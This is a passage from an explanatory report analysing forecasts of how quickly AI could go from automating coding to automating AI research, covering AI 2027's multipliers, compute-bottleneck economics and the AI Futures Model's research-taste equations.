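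The other method starts from Forethought's interviews with researchers, who imagined that thirty digital copies, each working thirty times faster than a person, had replaced each employee while compute kept growing at its usual rate. On average, they estimated that AI would advance about 5 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiply by 2.5 because SARs would all be as good as the best researcher, and arrive at 24.

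The agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring because both include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Forethought found these interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who already expect fast progress. The interviewees also disagreed about taste in choosing experiments. One thought that many people are already excellent at it and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that picked them more often would gain a great deal.

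### From human work to calendar time

If the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, from a at the start to b at the end, then H human-only years take:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

With a = 5 and b = 25, each year of human-only work takes about 0.1 calendar years, or five weeks. Two years of human-only work take about ten weeks, four take just under five months, and fifteen take a year and a half.

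Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a slightly lower median gap of 0.3 years, because it includes a 15% chance of no gap, and a 90th percentile of 0.95 years. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) then arrives in July 2027, four months after the superhuman coder (SC). Four FutureSearch forecasters' estimates of the gap have a median of 0.55 years and an 80% range of 0 to 2.1 years, which moves the SAR's arrival to October. Schwarz writes in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that FutureSearch also expects the SC much later, with a median of 2033.

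The simulation varies only the human-only time and treats the two multipliers as known, so its range is too narrow. The multiplier of 5 matters more, although it is a guess and all of the surveys went into estimating the 25. It matters more because progress is slowest at the start, and the first half of the work takes about 70% of the calendar time. If the SC's multiplier is 2.5 instead of 5, four human-only years take 0.63 calendar years instead of 0.4. If the SAR's is 12.5 instead of 25, they take 0.52. Even if the SAR's were 417, the rejected figure, they would still take 0.18.

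In *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains why the human-only years can be divided by the multiplier. The multiplier compares people with and without AI at the same stage of research, where the remaining discoveries are equally hard, and the human-only years already allow for discoveries getting harder. Lifland considers the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Some of the estimates began as Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland extrapolated to further milestones. The AI Futures Project's later model dropped this approach.

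### Lambert and Greenblatt on whether AI can learn to do research

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the language model Tülu 3, thinks the forecast is wrong about what researchers do. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert argues that AI research lacks "simple forms of verification". AlphaGo could become superhuman because it dealt only with Go, whereas researchers explore data, build intuitions and sometimes start a big training run on a hunch. AI agents improve by rapid trial and error against narrow signals such as benchmark scores. Lambert expected this to make models a bit better, but not to produce the sort of idea that led people to train GPT-3.

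In the Tülu 3 project, for example, the team found that a small set of synthetic data for teaching the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily raising a score.

In a comment on the Interconnects post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that AI 2027 already allows for much of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not expect enormous speedups from coding alone, and they assume that people would need years to get from an SC to a SAR. Greenblatt thought their multiplier of 5 was too high and expected about 3, but he defended their estimate that people without AI help would take 3 to 10 years, rather than something like 30. He argued that the field went from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-4 in about a decade, and that the step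 from SC to SAR seems smaller. He conceded that growth in computing power drove much of that decade's progress.

Greenblatt also thought companies could train AI on research even though research is hard to check. They could reward an AI when its idea improved a small model, or train it to forecast experimental results, as Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest. The skill might then generalise to larger questions, as many of AI's present abilities have.

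One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out, though, that some methods work only at large scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2. An AI that learned its taste by being rewarded for ideas that improve small models would learn to discard such methods. Forecasting the results of larger runs would avoid this problem, but each run costs far more and there are few of them to learn from.

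Lambert was not persuaded, calling the estimate of about five human-only years "not well grounded" and saying that AI's new abilities did not seem to be turning into scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt agreed that the estimate was poorly grounded but knew of no better approach, and thought the second point might be the real disagreement. If AI is making no progress on scientific reasoning or intuition, and a large, focused effort would make none either, then faster coding only gets AI stuck sooner.

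Short of that, the formula shows how much the disagreement matters. The entries below are calendar years:

| Human-only years | Multiplier rises from 5 to 25 | From 3 to 25 | From 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

If the SC's multiplier is 3, as Greenblatt expects, and the SAR's is still 25, then work that would take humans alone 3 to 10 years takes five to seventeen calendar months. Lambert offered no figures, but even thirty years of human-only work and much weaker multipliers would give a gap of about six years. A longer gap would require either even more human-only work or an AI that hardly speeds up research.

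### Newman on bottlenecks

Steve Newman, who also wrote the Second Thoughts essay, first criticised the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025). He argued, among other things, that the forecast chains one guess to another, so confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any single step. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a disclaimer in which they accept that the forecast relies heavily on intuition but argue that the evidence allows nothing better.

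Newman's main objection was that AI development involves many kinds of work. Besides running experiments, an AI company collects and cleans data, designs evaluations, manages training runs and tests for safety. If AI gives no help with activities that make up 1% of the work, it can't speed up the whole by more than a hundred times. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on skill at choosing experiments to get around such limits, but Newman expected that skill to be among the last that AI acquires.

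Greenblatt replied that the definition of a SAR rules this out. A SAR must outperform people overall at everything their research involves, including whatever would otherwise slow it down, and it works thirty times faster. Anyone who thinks some research activity will resist automation should therefore expect the SAR to arrive later, not to be less useful. Greenblatt conceded that the objection applies to the SC, which automates only the engineering. The objection therefore still applies to the multiplier of 5, which most affects the length of the gap.

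Newman largely accepted this. The follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdraws the argument from Amdahl's law and suggests that the human-only times may be too short. Newman's main uncertainty is now how fast AI will improve at messy tasks and at tasks without easily verifiable rewards. The essay for Second Thoughts adds that some faults appear only in use. For example, the self-driving car company Waymo discovered that its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night only after it had rented a car park for them in San Francisco. AI 2027's schedule leaves little time to learn from use, so the AI company's internal tests would have to find such faults instead.

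In a response that Newman quotes in the follow-up, Lifland argues that verifiability separates coding from research less neatly than people assume. A coding task that takes a few hours is easy to check. The final result of a project that takes months may be testable, but the decisions along the way are about as hard to judge as those in any other field. An AI that can handle such projects must already have learned from poor feedback, so Lifland expects AI to automate coding shortly before it automates vaguer kinds of work.

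Newman took this to mean that an SC would have to be close to a general human-level AI, and pointed out that developers would have to build it without an SC's help. After the SC arrives, a year of human work takes about five weeks. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up algorithmic progress by only 5% to 60% once it matched the best engineers on RE-Bench, so a year of human work would still take more than seven months. If developers must solve the problem of hard-to-check judgement before they can automate coding, the gap between the SC and the SAR gets shorter, but both arrive later.

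## 2025: how far a fixed supply of experiments limits faster coders

AI 2027 gives its superhuman coder no new chips, so its progress multipliers of 5 and 25 depend on how much more a company can learn from the chips it already has. In 2025, other forecasters and economists studied the same question using the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and two of them tried to estimate its main parameter from AI companies' spending.

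### The ceiling and the shortest possible gap

Set research compute K, labour L and the pace of progress Y all equal to 1 at today's level. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K still at 1, only the compute term is left:

Y → α^(1/ρ) as L → ∞

With equal weights, α is 1/2 and the limit is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. That is 32 times for ρ = −0.2, 4 times for ρ = −0.5, and 2 times for ρ = −1.

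Human-only time also holds compute fixed, so each ceiling implies a minimum gap between automated coding and automated research. If the ceiling is 2, for example, the gap is at least half its human-only time. The table applies this to AI 2027's central estimate of four human-only years. It also shows the result for 900 times the labour, equivalent to thirty times as many workers at thirty times the speed.

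| ρ | Ceiling | Four human-only years at the ceiling | Pace with 900 times the labour | Four human-only years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times | 6.5 weeks | 10 times | just under 5 months |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 1 year | 3.7 times | 13 months |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 times | 2 years |

AI 2027's guesses are close to the top row. Without the factor of 2.5 for better researchers, its adjustments for the speed, number and lost diversity of superhuman AI researchers multiply to about 10. With the manufacturing exponent of −0.4, the same labour would make progress less than 5 times as fast. The lower two rows are incompatible with AI 2027 unless AI also gets more out of each experiment, because even the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 is above the ceiling in both.

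These times are all optimistic for the start of the gap, when AI supplies almost unlimited coding but people still do the rest of the thinking. Progress also approaches the ceiling very slowly. With an exponent of −0.2, reaching a multiplier of 25 through labour alone would take about three million times today's labour.

The ceilings also depend on α, the weight on compute. In a competitive market, α should equal compute's share of research spending. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the three ceilings to 7.6, 2.3 and 1.5.

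### The case that experiments run short early

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a fixed supply of experiments would tightly limit faster coders. They think a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. But they think research also needs data from laboratories' experiments, and that effort can only partly replace this data.

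Of the software fields Erdil and Barnett have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, with each growing three- to fourfold a year. They say this suggests that experiments matter, though it can't show how well labour could replace them. For that they borrow the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, and they say that at this value an explosion would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

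Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, and more recently language models, have already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. This is directly relevant to what a superhuman coder could achieve, but it is weak evidence of a compute shortage, because partial automation would disappoint even with unlimited chips as long as people still had to do everything else. They acknowledge that they can infer little about experiments from it and that all of their evidence is of low quality.

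If they are right, a company with faster coders will soon be waiting for chips. AI can shorten that wait only once it is used throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in much of the wider economy. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* identifies real-world data as another bottleneck. It extrapolates trends in AI's economic impact and projects full automation of remote work in around a decade, or later if those trends slow.

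Erdil, who has since moved to Google DeepMind, still held much the same view in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about the software intelligence explosion. Erdil thought the evidence too weak to give it more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI took over the research.

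### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks the economic estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Most come from data where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but automated research might multiply labour by thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range.

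Most of the estimates also measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, economies behave more as if ρ were zero. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A human organisation might need decades to do this. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, though they might still need experiments to find out which new ways of working produce better models.

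Davidson sets the exponent most directly by working backwards from a ceiling on how much extra researchers could speed up progress. If a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers, they could run smaller experiments, stop them early, optimise every piece of software and come up with much better ideas. Davidson finds it implausible that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than thirtyfold. With equal weights, a ceiling above 30 requires an exponent above about −0.2, so Davidson's most likely range is −0.2 to 0.

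Davidson's range expresses a judgement about the answer as a parameter. If compute's weight is two-thirds, the same judgement requires an exponent above about −0.12. The judgement also draws on conversations with AI researchers and on the kind of brainstorming Kokotajlo and Lifland used, so it provides little independent support for AI 2027. Someone who found a tenfold limit believable would have no reason to accept the range, and Davidson says sceptics could reasonably take that position.

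Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop an explosion in its early stages, because exponents between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the difference appears sooner for the gap between coding and research. A thousand times the labour speeds up progress about 10 times with an exponent of −0.2 and 32 times with an exponent of 0. Progress that would take humans alone four years would therefore take almost five months at −0.2 and six weeks at 0.

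Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Erdil's estimate is a little lower, at 10–20%, but it is for an explosion within three years, while Davidson set no date.

### What companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu posted their estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum and later turned it into a paper. They looked at how four companies divided their research spending between staff and compute: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They counted each company in each year as one observation, which gave them 27.

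Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that will do a given amount of research. The CES function then implies:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 1, a company doubles its compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to the wage, and the split of spending stays the same. If σ is higher, compute takes a growing share of the budget as it gets cheaper.

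Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58. At that value, labour easily substitutes for compute, so a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on what more labour can produce.

But an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may teach researchers little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models:

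E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

E is the number of near-frontier experiments, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity, σ, is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

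The two versions give different results because the price of an experiment fell in one and rose in the other. A unit of computation got much cheaper, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper is substituting it for labour. If the share grows while the price is rising, the company must have no good substitute.

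| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Equivalent ρ | Ceiling with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | none |
| Raw compute, with its price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.12 | about 325 times |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | minus infinity if σ is really 0 | no speedup at all |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. They describe its results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes. It falls within Davidson's preferred range, though the margin of error runs from a ceiling of about 4 to no ceiling. The near-frontier estimate is also less extreme than it looks, because when Whitfill and Wu allow more for unreliable data, the top of its 95% range is about 0.7, the same as for manufacturing.

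Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are for research compute. Their only figure came from a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, so their estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Davidson thinks the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

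One statistical result favours the near-frontier version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the result, which should not happen if raw compute were the right measure. Both versions treat all workers as equally good, so neither can show what happens when AI makes researchers better rather than more numerous.

Later work has not settled how far a fixed supply of experiments limits progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on a possible bottleneck but leaves experimental compute out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute, training compute and data as separate limits on the feedback from better AI to better research. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which Patel (2026) cites in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* as a sign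 of what is coming. METR did not hold compute fixed, however, so its finding does not show where the limit lies.

Ho and Whitfill think analysis of existing data has little more to offer and propose experiments instead. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although that would take as much compute as a frontier training run.

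### Can better software supply more experiments?

In the calculations so far, a fixed supply of chips means a fixed supply of experiments. Davidson objects that a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Progress would then increase both inputs and raise the ceiling.

A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them if the company uses the compute they save to train a more capable frontier model. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress should then have slowed over the past decade, as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and it didn't. This is a good objection to a very tight limit. But the number of researchers and the size of the largest runs were both growing over that period, so we can't tell from that record what would happen if compute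 stopped growing.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to quantify this limit using the returns to research, r, here the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought estimates r at 1 to 4 from historical data and allowances for new abilities, then lowers this to 0.5 to 2 because the data come from a period of rapidly growing compute. At 0.5, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes about 30% less time.

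Ho and Whitfill make a larger correction. They start from estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, whose central values are mostly above 1 but very uncertain. They assume ρ = 0, so there is no ceiling. Even so, if compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and only labour grows, r falls to a third of the original estimates, which puts them all below 1. The fall would be smaller if experiments needed less compute as software improved, which the calculation does not include.

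Even with returns below 1, the gap between automated coding and automated research could be short, because a company may need only a few doublings to cross it, and those could happen quickly before the slowdown becomes severe. Waiting for results is a more immediate problem. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The usual growth models put no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so they can overestimate what a sudden large increase in AI workers would achieve.

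### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results also hold for large models, and some improvements help only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Davidson, discusses two examples, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text). This dependence on scale is a problem for automated researchers with little compute for experiments.

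Suppose a new method's efficiency relative to an old one grows with the tenth root of training compute, and the two are equally efficient at some level of compute. The new method would then be half as efficient as the old one at a thousandth of that compute, and twice as efficient at a thousand times that compute. A laboratory that screens ideas on small models would reject the new method, and automated coders would only make it do so sooner.

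Scale-dependence also affects how to interpret past progress. While compute was growing, each new model size gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries. Forethought suggests that with fixed hardware these would run out, and returns would diminish faster than the historical data imply. That would slow human researchers on fixed compute as well as AIs, so it would both lengthen the human-only time and lower the multiplier.

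On the other side, Forethought cites OpenAI's success in predicting some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was predicting the performance of a method it had already chosen. To choose between methods, a laboratory would need equally accurate forecasts for every candidate, including those whose advantages had not yet appeared. Forethought also notes that a company short of compute could turn to improvements that need little of it, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and software that lets models use tools. These might sustain progress, but nobody knows whether they would be enough to get from automated coding to automated research.

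### How far better taste raises the limit

Research taste can enter the CES function as a multiplier on compute. Let T be the value of the average experiment relative to today:

Y = [α(TK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As L grows without limit, Y now approaches T × α^(1/ρ), so doubling T, the value of each experiment, doubles the ceiling whatever ρ is. Better taste therefore helps more when labour is abundant. With ρ at −0.5 and today's labour, doubling T speeds up progress only about 1.4 times, because researchers' time is still scarce.

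Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gives a rough idea of how large T could be. It put the gain from everyone selecting experiments as well as the best employee at 3.25 times. Taking the square root of that gain, as they do for overall research ability, leaves a factor of 1.8, which raises the ceilings from 32, 4 and 2 to 58, 7.2 and 3.6. With an exponent of −1, the shortest time needed to do what humans alone would do in four years falls from two years to 13 months.

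Some of the gain doesn't require research judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland give guesses for how much a superhuman coder would save by debugging, redesigning and stopping experiments. The midpoints of these guesses multiply to about 3, which would raise a ceiling from 2 to 6. Their multiplier of 5 would then be possible even with an exponent of −1, and would take only about fifteen times today's labour.

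The rest has to come from better choices, and AI can't choose much better than the company's best people until its taste exceeds theirs. The ceiling therefore stays low early in the gap, when progress is slowest and most of the calendar time passes. The low ceiling also slows the research needed to improve AI's taste.

In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, good taste would include a better x, the ability to judge from small runs what will work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, so they in effect assume that AIs extrapolate no better than people. If an AI could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the full size as people do from runs a hundredth of it, the same chips would provide ten times as many useful experiments. Progress would then be much faster even if labour and experiments could not replace each other at all. But to learn this skill, the AI would need to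 check its predictions against full-scale runs, and a company with a fixed supply of chips can run few of them.

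## December 2025: the AI Futures Model gives research taste its own equation

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, then divided by a guess about how much AI would speed them up. In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the AI Futures Model, which instead calculates the gap from a curve in which AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The gap is the time AI's taste takes to rise from its level when AI takes over coding to the level of the best human researcher.

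### From coding to software progress

The model repeats one chain of calculations throughout the simulation. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, who had talked it through with Lifland and a colleague, summarised it in equations. Leaving out constants, the central ones are:

X = [αK^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R = T × X

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

X is experiment throughput, K is experiment compute, and L is coding labour. R is research effort, T is the company's average research taste, and S is software efficiency. Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. These feed back into L and T.

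The model treats coding labour separately. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and reaches 100% when AI can replace the coding staff. Until then, the remaining tasks limit coding output, because the model combines tasks with a substitution exponent of −2. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks with unlimited labour and the programmers concentrate on the rest, coding output rises 32-fold. The model then takes roughly the square root of this, giving a factor of 5.6, because adding coders in parallel helps less than making one coder faster.

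Experiment throughput uses the same constant-elasticity formula as the economists' work, with ρ at −0.155, inside the range that Davidson prefers. Extra compute also has diminishing returns of its own, so ten times the chips count as only 4.5 times the input. The developers are very unsure how much coding labour alone could speed up research, and their 90% range for the pace with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times today's. The table shows the effect of faster coding at different values of this ceiling, with ρ held at −0.155 and α adjusted to fit each one. The middle row uses 20, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

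| Pace with unlimited coding labour | Pace with coding 10 times faster | Pace with coding 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 20 times | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| 201 times | 3.3 times | 8.8 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed in AI 2027 that coding a hundred times faster would make research about five times faster, which is a little above the middle row. If the top row is right, automated coding hardly speeds up research, so AI would acquire research taste at close to the ordinary pace.

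Research taste multiplies experiment throughput, so doubling taste doubles research effort whether the company is short of coders or chips. If taste multiplied only compute, it would help less while labour was scarce. The two approaches give similar results once coding is abundant, as it is in the gap between automated coding and automated research.

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is 0.315 in the median run, so each doubling of software efficiency cuts its growth rate by about a fifth unless research effort rises. *GATE* has almost the same exponent, but doubling research spending in that model raises the growth rate by only about a tenth, while doubling research effort in the AI Futures Model doubles the growth rate.

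### A weaker coding milestone

The Project also replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder (AC) as its main coding milestone. Running on 5% of the company's compute, an AC must get as much coding done on its own as the company's present human coders would without AI. It does not need the superhuman coder's thirtyfold advantage in speed and numbers. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the forecasters call the AC a "somewhat weaker milestone" that suits their purpose better.

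The definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also changed, and now depends on research taste. A SAR placed in a company today would choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's best researcher. The new model's gap between automated coder and SAR starts from a weaker coder than AI 2027's did, so part of any difference in length between the two gaps comes from the definitions.

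The model estimates the effective compute needed for the AC by extrapolating METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time. Kokotajlo required a horizon of 3 years for the AC, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered his figure to 1 year. Lifland required about 125 years. One commenter called this overkill and Kokotajlo agreed, but others in the discussion defended the figure.

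The model sets the level of AI's research taste at the moment the AC arrives and derives the rest of the taste curve from that point. If a forecaster decides that coding needs ten times more effective compute than expected, the taste curve shifts by the same amount, even without new evidence about research taste. A mistake about coding therefore also shifts the predicted date of the SAR.

A later AC can also lengthen the time between AC and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything. When one commenter made time horizons harder to extend, that gap rose from 2.7 years to more than 4. A developer then used a different setting to delay the AC to the same date and got the same gap. The developer attributed this mainly to compute growing more slowly in later decades, so new chips add less to progress after an AC that arrives around 2040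 than after one that arrives around 2030.

### What the taste parameters mean

In the model, human research taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore makes a researcher's average experiment about 1.5 times as valuable. The 3.7 is close to the 3.25 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey for AI 2027.

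The model measures the AI's taste on the same scale. As the AI improves, it takes over the research decisions of everyone whose taste is worse, and the company's taste is the average over all the decision-makers, human and AI. This makes the early gains small. On the model's assumptions, an AI with the taste of the median researcher raises the company's average by 12%. An AI one standard deviation better raises it by 46%, and one as good as the best researcher raises it to 3.4 times its original level.

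The length of the gap depends on the spread of taste among people, the AI's taste when the AC arrives, and how fast its taste improves after that. This last factor, the slope, is the number of human standard deviations that AI gains in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lifland's median estimate is 2.1 and Kokotajlo's is 3. An AI that starts with the median researcher's taste has 3.1 standard deviations to gain, which takes about a year and a half of such progress at Lifland's slope and about a year at Kokotajlo's.

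| AI's taste when coding is automated | Slope of 2.1 | Slope of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the median researcher | 23 months | 16 months |
| Equal to the median researcher | 18 months | 12 months |
| One standard deviation above | 12 months | 8 months |

The slope values of 2.1 and 3 can't be gains per doubling of effective compute, although the commenter's summary describes the slope that way. A gain of 2.1 standard deviations per doubling would make taste 2.4 times as good with each doubling, whereas in the Project's median run each doubling makes it only about 1.19 times as good, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations. A gain of 2.1 therefore takes about five doublings, so effective compute must grow roughly 36-fold in a year at the 2025 pace.

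By the same figures, going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's takes a 200-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. By coincidence, that is close to the 2.5 orders of magnitude left in Davidson's model if coding is the easiest half of research. But Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, while in the AI Futures Model it grows by about 1.5, partly because the model's measure counts new abilities as well as savings in compute. The faster growth accounts for most of the difference between Davidson's gap of five years and the AI Futures Model's gap of a year and a half.

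These years also differ from the human-only years of AI 2027. A year of progress at the 2025 pace includes a year's growth in chips, while human-only time holds compute fixed, so a year and a half on the new scale could correspond to much longer on the old one. Converting the new years to calendar time means dividing them by how fast effective compute is growing relative to 2025. If effective compute grew three times as fast as in 2025 throughout the gap, the figures in the middle row of the table would shrink to six months and four months. Kokotajlo's run of the model put the AC in 2029 and the SAR in 2030. Slower chip growth and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas work against the speedup from automated coding, so the calendar gap need not be much shorter than the table's figures.

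The starting level of AI research taste is a guess. Kokotajlo checked it against intuition using one run of the model. When AI in that run made coding about ten times faster, it had the taste of the median researcher at an AI company, which Kokotajlo said "sounds about right". Kokotajlo would trust this kind of comparison between taste and coding speedup more than a link between taste and any particular time horizon.

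Another participant in the discussion cited three studies of AI-generated research ideas and AI predictions of experimental results. The participant argued from these that models from about a year earlier, with suitable tools or extra training, were already roughly as good as a PhD student at a top institution. But proposing good ideas is only part of research taste. In Kirgis and colleagues' later trial, the agents proposed sensible directions but failed to recognize that their evidence was weak, so a test of ideas alone would have overrated them.

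### Where the slope comes from

Nobody had a record of AI's research taste over time, so the Project estimated the slope from other skills. It looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on "a variety of metrics", which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does not list, and assumed that taste would improve at a similar rate.

The skills used to estimate the slope are very likely easier to check than research taste. Measuring how fast AI went from an average person's performance to an expert's requires scoring both people and AI on the same task several times over the years. Companies can also train AI against such scores. Research taste has no such score, which is why the forecasters had to borrow from other skills. If AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, a slope taken from those skills will be too high for taste, and the predicted gap will be too short.

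The metrics are arguably still worth using because they record what happened, whereas AI 2027 relied on a direct guess about the number of years. A company that has automated coding will also have a strong reason to find ways of training taste, and some skills that nobody trained directly have improved along with everything else. But this argument depends on how far skills generalise, which can't be determined from the historical data.

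The model has no variable for verifiability, or for how long it takes to find out whether a research decision was right. A user who thinks taste will be slow to learn has to lower the slope by hand. According to the commenter's reading of the Project's sensitivity analysis, the slope affects the time from AC to ASI more than any other parameter. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought this assumption was a little optimistic where synthetic data is hard to rely on, and gave it as one reason for forecasting the AC later than the model does.

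One commenter objected to treating taste as a general skill that rises with effective compute. The commenter argued that taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative, and that researchers acquire it only by running experiments or learning from people who have. In the commenter's view, these intuitions apply less well as models get larger and methods change, so researchers eventually have to return to trial and error. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would therefore give an AI a good start but would not keep its taste current.

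In the model, more experiments improve AI's taste only indirectly, by making software more efficient, which raises effective compute. A company that doubled its training compute without running extra experiments would get the same improvement in taste as one that doubled its software efficiency through research. If the commenter is right, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the improvement of taste as well as limit what a company can do with good taste. The gap between automated coding and automated research would then be longest for a company with plenty of coders and few chips.

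### When taste alone can sustain acceleration

The slope also decides what happens after AI has taken over all of the research. Suppose the company gets no more chips and no further benefit from faster coding. Progress can still speed up if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, taste rises in proportion to S^m, and the equation for software becomes:

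growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, growth gets faster as software improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, although in the full model progress eventually slows as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. If m is smaller than β, each improvement in taste is too small to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress slows unless more compute or better coding makes up the difference.

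In Lifland's median run, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition fails. The speedup that AI gives to research still doubles again and again, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, by a factor of:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

That comes to 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027, b was about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months with b at 0.7 and about 45 months with b at 1.2.

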